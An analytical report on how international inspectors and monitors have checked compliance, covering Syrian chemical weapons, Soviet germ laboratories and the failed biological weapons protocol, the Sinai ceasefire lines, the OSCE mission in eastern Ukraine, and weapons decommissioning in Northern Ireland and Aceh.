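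At one site in Syria, inspectors dug up decaying barrels. Samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples taken in January 2026 contained a second. In May 2026, teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites in north-western and central Syria. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some of the bombs matched the types used in the 2017 attacks and that the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta.

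In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026). In August, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. DW reported that 67 countries sponsored the decision and nobody opposed it. The 2021 suspension had required Syria to first complete everything demanded in 2020, which it had not done, but in November 2025 the members allowed the council to consider progress instead. This was a reasonable way to treat a new government that was cooperating, but Syria got its vote back before anyone could say that its declaration was complete.

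Syria's government wants to finish eliminating the country's chemical weapons, but it doesn't know everything Assad's officials hid. They concealed or destroyed records, and some sites are mined or damaged. In January 2026, inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff for several weeks that spring because of threats in the region. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that Israeli air strikes had at times stopped the work completely.

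Russia still disputes the findings. Its ambassador accused the OPCW of looking for hidden weapons to convict the old government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has an interest in exposing Assad, and it is holding 18 suspects for trial. But laboratories chosen by the OPCW analysed the samples, and OPCW inspectors were present when the munitions were found. Damascus would have had difficulty staging all this, and the finds fit suspicions that the assessment team had recorded years earlier.

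The 19 issues were still open in September 2026, according to Defence24. By November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. That month the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members that a team had just identified more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria is asking for a joint timetable to finish the inspections.

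### The Soviet laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It allows research into defences and sets no numerical limit on quantities. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. When the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to study the outbreak in the early 1990s, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that animals had died further along the same line. They could tell from this pattern that the anthrax had come through the air, without needing to enter the laboratory.

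Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed inside account after defecting to Britain in October 1989. He said that Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, was developing germ weapons on a huge scale, including forms of plague that resisted antibiotics. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

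After private protests from London and Washington, the Soviet government let a British and American team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors found a test chamber with marks that looked to them like explosion damage. At an institute in Siberia, a staff member mentioned work on the smallpox virus, which the World Health Organization allowed at only two laboratories, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The hosts denied or explained away what the visitors noticed. According to Alibek, his organisation had cleaned the buildings beforehand and filled as much of the visit as it could with speeches and long meals.

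The visitors left convinced that the programme was real, but they had found no weapons. Everything they saw could also have had a lawful purpose, such as vaccine production or defence research. The British and American governments kept most of the evidence secret, partly to avoid embarrassing Gorbachev, so outsiders could not judge it.

A Soviet team visited four American sites in December 1991. Alibek, a member of the team, concluded that the United States had given up its offensive programme, but he says his superiors still wanted a report accusing the Americans. Each government sent experts into the other's laboratories, but neither changed its official position much as a result.

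In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and banned it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling, interviews and recording. The three countries had to agree separately on rules for military sites. Visitors to a veterinary vaccine plant at Pokrov found hardened bunkers and far more capacity than the plant seemed to need. In return, Russian teams visited Pfizer plants in the United States and a vaccine factory in Britain.

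The visits ended in a dispute over military sites. Russia asked for more access to British and American facilities, including some abroad, and talks on the rules lapsed in the mid-1990s. No foreign team ever entered the main Russian military laboratories, and the US government still says that Russia has an offensive programme. Alibek's story about Stepnogorsk was easier to check because the plant now belonged to independent Kazakhstan. In 1995 the Kazakh government let in American officials, who saw fermenters several storeys high. As in Syria, outsiders could inspect the site properly only after the government that had built the programme lost control of it.

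### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection protocol. It would have required them to declare sites such as biodefence laboratories, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. International staff would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations, with limits on access to protect secrets. The chairman of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete draft in March 2001.

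The United States rejected the protocol in July. American officials said it would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk without making them more confident that others were complying. In December they proposed ending the negotiations, and the convention's review conference broke up without agreement. Daley notes that the convention still had no standing inspection system in 2026.

Some evidence supported the American position. In September 2001, the New York Times revealed that US officials had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether a terrorist or a foreign government could do the same unnoticed. It seems that one could. The plant made only harmless substitutes for anthrax, but it was still an awkward secret for the United States because a foreign inspector might have mistaken it for a weapons plant.

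### Two measures of dual use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a general explanation for such different results, based on two properties of a technology: how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how far it is integrated into armed forces and the economy. A monitor needs more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely integrated. The paper sorts 24 technologies by these properties, and some moved between groups over time.

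| Can observers tell military use apart? | How widely is it used? | Expected result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Narrowly | Best chance of a deal | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Yes | Widely | A deal with little or restricted access | Warships |
| No | Narrowly | A deal with intrusive inspections | Nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| No | Widely | A "dead zone" with almost no deals | Biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

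The best evidence for this argument comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the American missile freeze proposal of 1964 included inspections of both. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and American intelligence could easily tell them apart. This change, along with better reconnaissance satellites, made inspectors unnecessary for SALT I. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw as the technology improved. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

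The account works less well for the two cases here. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as narrow because few military units use chemical weapons, although the chemical industry is everywhere. They count modern biotechnology as wide. Yet elsewhere in the same article they say that both chemical and biological weapons are handled by specialised units and have civilian counterparts throughout the economy. If that description is right, the second measure cannot explain why one convention has inspectors and the other doesn't. They also treat the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement in the dead zone, as support for their theory because nobody can verify it. That is a fair judgment of the convention, but it makes their prediction harder to disprove.

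The difference may lie more in the first measure, which they score only as high or low. An army that wants to use nerve gas needs tonnes of it, made from a fairly short list of ingredients, some of which have little other use. That gives inspectors something to count. Anthrax occurs in nature, and a small sample can grow into a large stock within weeks, so a government can keep the knowledge and the fermenters without keeping a stock for inspectors to find.

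Politics is the obvious rival explanation for the protocol's failure. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the causes, and thinks the technology made them harder to settle. The disputes over confidentiality and biodefence were about what inspectors might see, so they fit Vaynman and Volpe's theory quite well. In the separate dispute over export controls, several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western restrictions on selling biological equipment, and Western governments refused. They would probably have disagreed about this even if biological weapons had been easy to spot.

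The strongest evidence for a political explanation is that other governments read the same draft and reached a different conclusion. Britain was ready to accept the protocol even though it had a large pharmaceutical industry and biodefence secrets of its own. The American administration that took office in January 2001 was sceptical of arms control treaties and left the treaty limiting missile defences soon afterwards. Biotechnology made a weak protocol likely, because inspectors would have missed a lot, but whether to accept a weak protocol rather than none was a political choice.

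In Syria, politics mattered even more. The chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention and most of the suspicions were the same before and after December 2024, but the Syrian government's willingness to have inspectors find anything changed.

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone as well, because any sign of its purpose would be hidden in code and the technology is spreading through every part of the economy. They suggest that governments regulate what AI systems do instead of who has them, although that means responding only after harm has occurred. But their data exclude components that cannot be weapons by themselves, and they name the microprocessor as an example. Their conclusion is therefore about AI systems, and is much weaker evidence about limits on chips, which are physical objects that a monitor can count.

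## Ceasefire lines in Sinai and eastern Ukraine

Tanks and artillery are much easier to recognise than a fermenter growing anthrax, but an army can move them overnight, so monitors on a ceasefire line have to keep watching. They also deal with two hosts, one on each side of the line, and each wants to know what the other is doing. In Sinai, monitors helped Egypt and Israel move from war in 1973 to a peace that has lasted more than four decades. In eastern Ukraine, monitors kept recording ceasefire violations, often hundreds a day, until Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

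### The American stations in the passes

After the 1973 war, Israel still held most of Sinai, including the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for a large armoured force crossing the peninsula. Israel feared another surprise attack. In March 1975 its defence minister, Shimon Peres, said Israel needed twelve hours' warning and the deal on offer would give it six. Under an agreement signed that September, Israel withdrew from the passes and the United States agreed to monitor them. The agreement also limited each side to 8,000 soldiers and 75 tanks in the areas next to a buffer zone, and UN troops inspected those areas every two weeks.

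*Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) describes the American system, in which civilian operators used 200 to 300 sensors along the approaches to the passes. Most were seismic and could detect a vehicle 500 metres away and a person 50 metres away. Technicians placed them in strings of three at right angles to the road. A heavier vehicle set off the sensors farther from the road, which gave a rough idea of its weight. When a sensor sent a radio signal, operators at a watch station tried to identify the cause with binoculars or a night scope. If they saw a violation, the State Department officer on duty sent the same report simultaneously to Egypt, Israel and the UN, which could receive it within five minutes.

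The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic, aircraft and animals. In almost four years the Americans reported 90 violations, or about one for every 3,200 activations. They attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and could not identify the aircraft or people behind the other 21. The sensors were close to the Israeli zone and far from the Egyptian one, so these counts do not show that Israel committed many more violations than Egypt. A joint commission under a UN chairman settled every case.

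The American monitors also kept false alarms from escalating. Early on, Israeli target practice and Egyptian blasting at a building site each made the other side fear the war had restarted, and the monitors quickly explained what was happening.

It is less clear how much the sensors contributed. The US Congress's auditors concluded in 1977 that the surveillance mattered less than the visible presence of Americans. The UN force's Finnish commander, Ensio Siilasvuo, thought the equipment was old-fashioned and added very little security. Vannoni replies that simple equipment was an advantage, because both armies could understand it and had less reason to suspect the Americans of spying. Neither army tried to attack through the passes, so nobody found out how well the system would have warned of an attack.

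### A count every two weeks

The peace treaty of March 1979 returned the rest of Sinai to Egypt in stages and divided the peninsula and a strip of Israel into four zones.

| Zone | Location | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Western Sinai, near the Suez Canal | 22,000 Egyptian troops, 230 tanks, 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | 4,000 Egyptian troops with light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
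| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border | Egyptian civilian police only |
| D | A strip inside Israel | 4,000 Israeli troops without artillery |

An Egyptian armoured attack would have to cross two zones where tanks were forbidden, so even one tank in either zone would be a warning. The monitors could look for tanks without having to judge anyone's intentions.

The UN was supposed to monitor compliance, but the Soviet Union vetoed an extension of the UN force's mandate in July 1979. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Security Council reported in May 1981 that it could not agree on a replacement. Egypt and Israel then signed a protocol creating their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), with American troops, observers and money. The American field mission carried out the inspections until the MFO took over in April 1982.

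The American mission began each verification round with two days of low-altitude flights. Four teams then drove to the bases and counted soldiers and weapons by hand. Each team had two American civilians and a liaison officer from the inspected country. Zone A took two days, and Zones B and C took one day each.

The MFO's Civilian Observer Unit works in much the same way, travelling by car and helicopter with liaison officers from the host country. In February 2024 the MFO completed its 1,000th round, an average of about two a month since 1982. Either government can also demand an extra inspection within 48 hours. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) reported that the unit had 15 observers, all American, about half on loan from the diplomatic service and the rest former military personnel.

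The observers report what they find to both governments. Liaison officers on each side, connected by direct telephone lines, first try to settle any problem. If they fail, the problem goes to a joint committee of generals and then to ministers. The MFO does not publish the results, which makes it easier for a government to correct a violation without embarrassment. It also means outsiders cannot judge how well the two sides have kept to the limits.

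The treaty allows Egypt and Israel to change the limits by mutual consent. When Israel left Gaza in 2005, they agreed that Egypt could station 750 border guards in Zone C along the Gaza border. From 2011, Israel accepted much larger Egyptian deployments to fight Islamist militants in northern Sinai. Observers then had to compare their counts with the treaty limits plus any increases the two governments had agreed to.

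Such exceptions let the treaty survive a threat that nobody foresaw in 1979, but they can lead to disputes about what one side approved and for how long. In September 2025, Axios reported that Israel had asked the United States to press Egypt over its military build-up in Sinai. Egypt said it had coordinated its deployments with Israel.

### Counting explosions in eastern Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, with the agreement of all 57 member states, including Russia and Ukraine. Fighting soon broke out in the east between the Ukrainian army and armed groups backed by Russia. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 assigned the monitors to check a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. ZIF's *Monitoring and Verification* puts the mission's size at about 850 people. In February 2021, nearly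 550 of its unarmed monitors were working in the war zone, 39 of them Russian citizens, according to the Kyiv Post.

The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine sent out 5,112 patrols and flew drones 1,603 times in eastern Ukraine in the second half of 2020, according to its report *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021). Of its 27 cameras, 19 were on the government side and only four were on the other side, because those in control there refused the help needed to install more.

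UATV (2022) reported that the mission observed almost 94,000 ceasefire violations in 2021. This number cannot be compared with the 90 violations in the Sinai passes because the OSCE counted single shots and explosions. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) lists about 25,000 bursts of gunfire, 14,000 explosions and 9,300 projectiles in flight among the 48,749 violations recorded in the year after the sides agreed to strengthen the ceasefire in July 2020. One night's fighting could therefore add hundreds of violations. The total also depended on where the mission had cameras and patrols.

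### Why the monitors rarely named a culprit

The monitors recorded 110 explosions in Donetsk region over four days in December 2021. They identified three as impacts and 12 as outgoing fire, and could not classify the other 95, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records almost 800 ceasefire violations over four days* (2021).

A monitor who hears a distant explosion at night may not know whether a gun has fired or a shell has landed. A monitor who sees the muzzle flash and knows who holds that position can easily tell who fired. Otherwise, someone has to find the crater, which can show the direction the shell came from. But several positions may lie in that direction, and the gun may have moved by the time a patrol gets there. The best evidence comes from examining both the firing position and the crater, which were often on opposite sides of the front line.

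The mission's mandate was also narrow. A fact sheet by the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (2021) stated, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts." The mission could report where a shell had landed and from which direction it had come, and governments could draw their own conclusions. An explicit accusation would have been risky because the mission needed Russia's consent each time its mandate came up for renewal, even though Russia denied being a party to the war. The monitors also lived among the people they might have to accuse. Ukrinform's *OSCE observers elaborate on blocking of patrolling in occupied Donetsk* (2021) reported that in October 2021 a crowd outside the monitors' hotel in Donetsk city kept patrols from entering or leaving.

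Drones did not solve the problem. In the second half of 2020, about 70% of the mission's long-range drone flights lost satellite navigation because of suspected jamming. The mission could not tell which side was responsible, because the jammer could have been many kilometres away and the drones often flew near the front line.

### Refusals and the open border

The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine recorded 193 restrictions on its movement in the second half of 2020, affecting about 4% of its patrols in the east. About 93% of them occurred in areas outside government control. The restrictions were concentrated in the south of Donetsk region, where about 61% of patrols faced at least one.

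There had been 659 restrictions in the first half of the year, but the fall does not show that access improved by nearly that much. The mission sent out fewer patrols during the pandemic, and the armed groups had closed the checkpoint where it had previously met the most refusals. A closed road that no patrol tries to use adds no refusal to the statistics. In 2021 the total was back up to 851.

The most damaging gap was at the Russian border, about 400 kilometres of which lay outside Ukrainian government control. In the second half of 2020, armed groups blocked the monitors on 32 of 55 visits to border areas in Luhansk region and on four of 105 in Donetsk region. They also failed to provide the security guarantees the mission needed to open bases nearby, so patrols spent much of the short winter day driving there and back. The mission concluded that its border observations did not amount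 to comprehensive and independent monitoring. A separate OSCE mission watched two crossing points from the Russian side until Russia refused to extend it in September 2021.

Because the mission could not keep watch on the border with Russia, it could not establish whether weapons were leaving the war. If monitors confirmed the withdrawal of 100 guns from the front, but another 100 could arrive from Russia unseen, they would still know little about how many guns the armed groups had. The mission occasionally saw cross-border traffic. In August 2018, for example, one of its drones filmed trucks crossing at night on a dirt track. But it could not tell from these sightings how much was arriving or what was in the trucks.

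### Why one line held

Terrain, the most obvious difference between the two cases, made monitoring easier in Sinai but did not make Egypt or Israel want it. Few people lived in Sinai, tanks had few routes across it, and its dry soil was ideal for seismic sensors. The front line in eastern Ukraine ran through towns and minefields. Sinai had the same terrain in May 1967, when the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser ordered out an earlier UN force, and war followed in June. Terrain also had nothing to do with the closed checkpoints in Donetsk region.

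Ukraine also had clear limits, so they do not explain the difference either. The February 2015 agreement required both sides to pull back heavy weapons to create security zones 50 to 140 kilometres wide, depending on the weapon. In 2021 the monitors still found 1,892 weapons on the wrong side of the withdrawal lines, even though these violations were much easier to identify than the side responsible for an explosion.

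The guarantors probably mattered more. The United States could offer aid and reassurance to both Egypt and Israel, and was not fighting either of them. Russia helped negotiate the Minsk agreements while it was arming one side. It could also block the OSCE mission's mandate, which lapsed in March 2022 because Russia would not extend it. A veto also ended the UN force in Sinai, but Egypt and Israel set up a replacement.

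Egypt and Israel cooperated with the American monitors because both governments wanted the settlement to last and neither wanted the monitoring to fail. Egypt was getting its territory back, and Israel was removing its strongest neighbour from the conflict. Their cooperation wasn't always friendly. Officials on both sides delayed permission for the Americans' radio relays, and former operators say both armies deliberately tested the system.

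Ukraine and Russia wanted incompatible settlements. The Minsk agreements promised special status for the areas outside Ukrainian government control. Ukrainian leaders feared that this would give Russia a permanent hold over their country's policies, and Russia seemed to want it for that reason. Russia and the armed groups also had reason to keep monitors away from the border, since full access could have exposed Russia's part in the war.

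The hosts therefore seem to have consented partly because of what they wanted from the settlement. The guarantor's influence is hard to separate from this, because American aid helped make peace attractive to Egypt and Israel.

### What Fortna found

Two cases cannot show whether monitors themselves help a ceasefire last. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied this question using larger samples of wars between states in *Peace Time* (2004) and of civil wars in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008).

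Monitoring missions often go to hard cases, which can hide any benefit they have. In a hypothetical set of 100 ceasefires, 50 are easy cases with a 20% chance of failure and 50 are hard cases with a 60% chance. If monitors always halve the risk, and go to 40 of the hard cases and ten of the easy ones, about 13 of the 50 monitored ceasefires will fail, compared with 14 of the 50 unmonitored ones, so the monitors would seem to make almost no difference.

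Fortna dealt with this by comparing ceasefires of similar difficulty. Her statistical models estimate the risk that war resumes at a given time $t$, if it has not resumed already. In simplified form,

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta M+\gamma X}.$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the baseline risk, $M$ is 1 if there is a mission and 0 if not, and $X$ stands for measures of difficulty, such as whether the war ended without a clear winner. If $e^{\beta}$ is 0.5, a mission halves the risk. Fortna found that after civil wars, peacekeepers tend to go where peace is harder to keep. After accounting for this, she found that they reduced the risk of another civil war by more than half. After wars between states, she found that peace lasted longer with measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes.

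The models can adjust only for difficulties that someone has measured, and a government's private willingness to keep the peace is hard to measure. Most missions also need the hosts' consent. If the governments that consent are also the ones that want peace, the estimate overstates the monitors' effect. The OSCE's experience shows that consent on paper can be a poor sign of willingness, so the bias may not be very large, but it cannot be ruled out with these models.

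Later studies support part of Fortna's conclusion. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched civil wars that had UN missions with similar wars that did not. They found that peace lasted longer with a mission, but saw no evidence that missions shortened ongoing wars. The difference matters for eastern Ukraine because the shooting there never completely stopped. Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen (2005) disagreed with Fortna about wars between states. They found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to collapse, and doubted that strong terms could prevent this.

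Most of this research also pools unarmed observers with armed peacekeepers, who may have to protect civilians or disarm armed groups as well as monitor a ceasefire line. It is therefore stronger evidence that outside missions help than that a few hundred unarmed monitors would be enough.

### What Ukraine might get

By late November 2026, nobody had set up a new monitoring mission on the front line in Ukraine, because there was no general ceasefire to monitor. A March 2025 halt to attacks on energy facilities had no independent monitors, and Ukraine and Russia accused each other of breaking it.

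In December 2025, European leaders meeting in Berlin proposed a US-led monitoring system with other countries taking part. It would warn of attacks, attribute violations and respond to them. A statement in Paris the following month added a special commission to decide who was responsible for a violation and what should follow. Unlike the OSCE mission, the new monitors would therefore have the power to attribute blame. On 19 November 2026, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine reaffirmed that security guarantees should follow the Berlin and Paris commitments, according to *Germany, France, UK, Ukraine urge Russia to agree to winter energy ceasefire* (News, 2026).

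The power to attribute violations is of limited use without evidence. The United States could use satellites to see Russian forces massing behind the front, and would need no one's permission. Working out who fired a mortar shell or launched a small drone would be much harder by satellite, and may still require people on the ground on both sides. Russia would have to admit the people on its side, and nothing in the plans can force it to.

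Britain and France are also preparing a multinational force, but it would not monitor the front. According to a Guardian report summarised in 24 Chasa's *Турция ще води операция за разминирането на Черно море* (2026), the troops would stay far from the line and help rebuild the Ukrainian army, and could return fire if Russia attacked them. An exercise in Poland was to test the plans with 2,800 troops from 11 countries. Russia may well see such a force as an ally of Ukraine, which would make the force a poor choice as a neutral monitor.

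Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in an interview published on 29 November that Ukraine was ready to stop fighting at the current line. Raufoglu's *Trump Calls Zelenskyy's Cease-Fire Proposal 'Progress' As Ukraine Talks Set To Intensify* reports that the former American official Thomas Melia warned about a ceasefire without credible monitoring and consequences for violations. The next day, another round of talks still had no date, according to Arab News' *Ukraine's Zelensky discusses security guarantees with top NATO commander*.

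Ukraine and its allies have proposed starting with a winter truce on energy facilities, which would be much easier to monitor than the front. Power stations are large and few, and if a missile hits one deep inside Ukraine, there is little doubt about who fired it. But on 19 November Russian President Vladimir Putin said he would no longer discuss such a truce after Ukraine's attack on the bridge to Crimea, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Coalition of the Willing calls on Russia to accept winter energy truce*.

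## Weapons of armed groups in Northern Ireland and Aceh

Rifles and explosives are easier to hide than tanks, so outsiders can only estimate how many an underground group has. International monitors still oversaw the disarmament of two such groups in 2005. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought for about thirty years to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) had fought almost as long for the independence of Aceh, an Indonesian province. The monitors could not prove that they had received every weapon, but neither group went back to war.

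### The sealed dumps

The *Initial Report* of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning records that the British and Irish governments created the commission on 24 September 1997 to oversee the disposal of paramilitary weapons. By 2005 its members were John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, and Andrew Sens, an American diplomat. They had to make weapons permanently inaccessible or unusable. They could not legally record serial numbers, presumably because a number could link a gun to a killing. They dealt with a single IRA representative and waited for the IRA to produce its weapons rather than searching for them.

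By the spring of 2000 the IRA had handed over no weapons. That May, as a first step, it agreed to let Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a leading figure in South Africa's African National Congress, inspect some of its arms dumps. Their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa 2000), issued in June, stated that they had seen a substantial amount of weapons and explosives and had made sure that nobody could use them without the inspectors finding out, but it did not explain how. The Mail & Guardian reported that the IRA had driven them there in a vehicle with blacked-out windows, and said the seal was most likely concrete. According to Cadwallader, people thought there were three dumps.

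The inspectors returned that October. Foot-and-mouth disease delayed their next visit until May 2001, when Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2001) confirmed in *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* that nobody had tampered with the contents. This gave them continuity of knowledge over those dumps only. In the House of Lords, Lord Laird asked whether the visits had produced a detailed list of weapons and, if not, what merit they had (Hansard 2000). The minister repeated the assurance that the weapons could not be used without detection. Laird had a point, since the IRA could have resumed fighting with weapons from other dumps and left the sealed ones alone. The visits were more useful as practice for the IRA in showing its weapons to outsiders without giving away where it kept them.

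### Counting against an estimate

The IRA put some weapons beyond use in front of the commission in October 2001, April 2002 and October 2003. It put the last and largest batch beyond use in September 2005, after its leaders ended their armed campaign in July and ordered every unit to dump its arms. De Chastelain and Nieminen handled each weapon themselves. They compared their inventory with estimates that the British and Irish security forces had supplied in 2004. In the Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commissioners said that the inventory was consistent with the estimates and that they believed it covered the IRA's whole arsenal.

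De Chastelain explained to journalists that the estimates were ranges, according to the *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005) in CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict. Much of the material was 20 years old. Breakaway groups had taken some of it, and some had probably been lost when the person who hid it died.

Suppose the security forces think that a group has between 800 and 1,200 rifles. If it hands over 600, at least 200 are missing. If it hands over 1,000, the count is consistent with the estimate, but the group could still be keeping 200. Monitors can therefore use a range to detect a large shortfall but not a small one. The range is more useful if the group doesn't know it, because otherwise the group can hand over just more than the minimum. The security forces gave the commission their figures in confidence,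 though newspapers had published many guesses.

The commissioners had other evidence. Most of the ammunition was still in sealed manufacturers' boxes, but a lot of it was loose, in belts or as single rounds of many sizes. De Chastelain took this to mean that the IRA had collected it from individuals and small hiding places. He had also heard second-hand from the security forces that IRA members were searching the country for weapons. A group making a token gesture would more likely have emptied only a few big bunkers. He had asked the IRA whether this was everything, and its representative had said yes. De Chastelain acknowledged that the commission could be wrong, saying, "Yes, I suppose, but we don't believe we are."

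### Two clergymen and no photographs

The IRA refused to allow photographs. Two clergymen watched the decommissioning instead: Harold Good, a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest. In their *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid* (2005), they described following the whole process minute by minute, which made it hard to believe a rumour that the IRA had handed over dummy weapons. They also declared that, beyond any shadow of doubt, the IRA's arms were gone. Their observations could not establish this, because they saw only the weapons the commission dealt with and would not have seen any the IRA had kept.

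Many unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, remained unconvinced. Ian Paisley led the largest unionist party, the Democratic Unionist Party. In *Statement by Ian Paisley on the Decommissioning of Weapons by the IRA*, Paisley (2005) complained that there were no photographs, no inventory and no account of the method, and that the only proof that the IRA had decommissioned all its weapons was its own word. He ignored the estimates, but they could not have ruled out that the IRA had kept a modest reserve either.

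Ian Paisley met the commissioners the next day. In *Statement by Ian Paisley, after meeting with the Independent International Commission* (2005), he reported that the clergymen, Good and Reid, had arrived with the IRA. He also reported that neither the government nor the commission had chosen them, and he inferred that the IRA had. Good and Reid denied this and said that somebody involved in peace work had approached each of them separately. The IRA must at least have accepted them, since they could not have reached the site otherwise, and a party that can turn witnesses away will probably turn away the most hostile ones.

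Danny Kennedy, of the smaller Ulster Unionist Party, had known Good for years and had no doubt that both men were telling the truth. In *Statement by Danny Kennedy, after meeting with the Independent International Commission*, Kennedy (2005) still called for the inventory. The witnesses had convinced him that the event took place, but he wanted to know how much the IRA had given up.

De Chastelain had pressed the IRA for more openness for years, but he thought there would have been no disarmament without confidentiality. The IRA would not do anything that looked like surrender. The armed groups on either side also did not want to be seen disarming faster than their enemies, so the commission agreed to withhold all its inventories until the process was over and then give them to the two governments. De Chastelain told journalists that they would eventually see the figures.

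The commission had asked sceptics to wait for its evidence, but in 2011 it decided to withhold the details. *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, by the Northern Ireland secretary, Paterson, quotes its reasons, which were that the details could encourage attacks on groups that had disarmed and discourage others from disarming. The US State Department now holds the records. Secrecy may well have helped persuade the remaining groups to disarm. CAIN's *Reports and Statements by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* lists several that did so by February 2010, including the Ulster Defence Association, a large unionist paramilitary group.

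In Northern Ireland, the public had to trust five witnesses. Engineers are looking for ways to confirm facts about a data centre without revealing its secrets, which would reduce the need for such witnesses.

### 840 weapons in Aceh

GAM and the Indonesian government signed a peace agreement in Helsinki on 15 August 2005, with Ahtisaari as mediator. By the end of the year, GAM was to disband 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons. Indonesia was to withdraw all the soldiers and police it had sent from outside the province, leaving 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police. The Aceh Monitoring Mission, with about 220 monitors from Europe and five South-East Asian countries, checked whether both sides complied.

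Because the number of weapons to be handed over was fixed, the monitors did not have to estimate how many guns GAM owned, only decide which ones counted. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some Indonesian officials wanted to count only working foreign-made weapons, while GAM wanted credit for homemade ones too. The officials' rule would have excluded usable guns, and GAM's would have let it fill its quota with scrap. Pieter Feith, the Dutch diplomat in charge, ruled that a weapon counted if it worked and had a steel barrel and a steel chamber. Schulze (2007), in *Mission Not So Impossible*, adds that it had to be able to fire lethal ammunition.

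The monitors rejected 178 of the 1,018 weapons that GAM brought in. The government still disputed 71 of those they accepted, but TerraDaily reported that the monitors had the final say on a weapon's condition. These are the mission's figures, as given in the World Bank's *Aceh Conflict Monitoring Update*:

| Stage (2005) | Weapons handed over | Accepted | Accepted but disputed by the government | Soldiers withdrawn | Police withdrawn |
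| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 279 | 243 | 17 | 6,671 | 1,300 |
| October | 291 | 233 | 35 | 6,097 | 1,050 |
| November | 286 | 222 | 15 | 5,596 | 1,350 |
| December | 162 | 142 | 4 | 7,628 | 2,150 |
| Total | 1,018 | 840 | 71 | 25,890 | 5,850 |

(The mission's total for soldiers is about 100 below the sum of the four stages.)

Under the agreement, Indonesia would make each withdrawal as soon as the monitors had confirmed the matching stage of disarmament, according to the German research centre BICC. But the first 1,300 police left on 14 September, a day before GAM gave up its first gun. After the first stage, GAM had delivered 29% of its weapons and Indonesia had withdrawn 26% of the soldiers it would eventually remove. After the third, the shares were 83% and 71%. By these figures, if the deal had collapsed halfway, neither side would have carried out a much larger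 share of its commitment than the other.

Indonesia's steps were easier to reverse than GAM's, though, because withdrawn soldiers can return, while a rifle in three pieces is unusable. Indonesia partly offset GAM's greater risk by releasing about 1,700 GAM prisoners before the group handed over any weapons.

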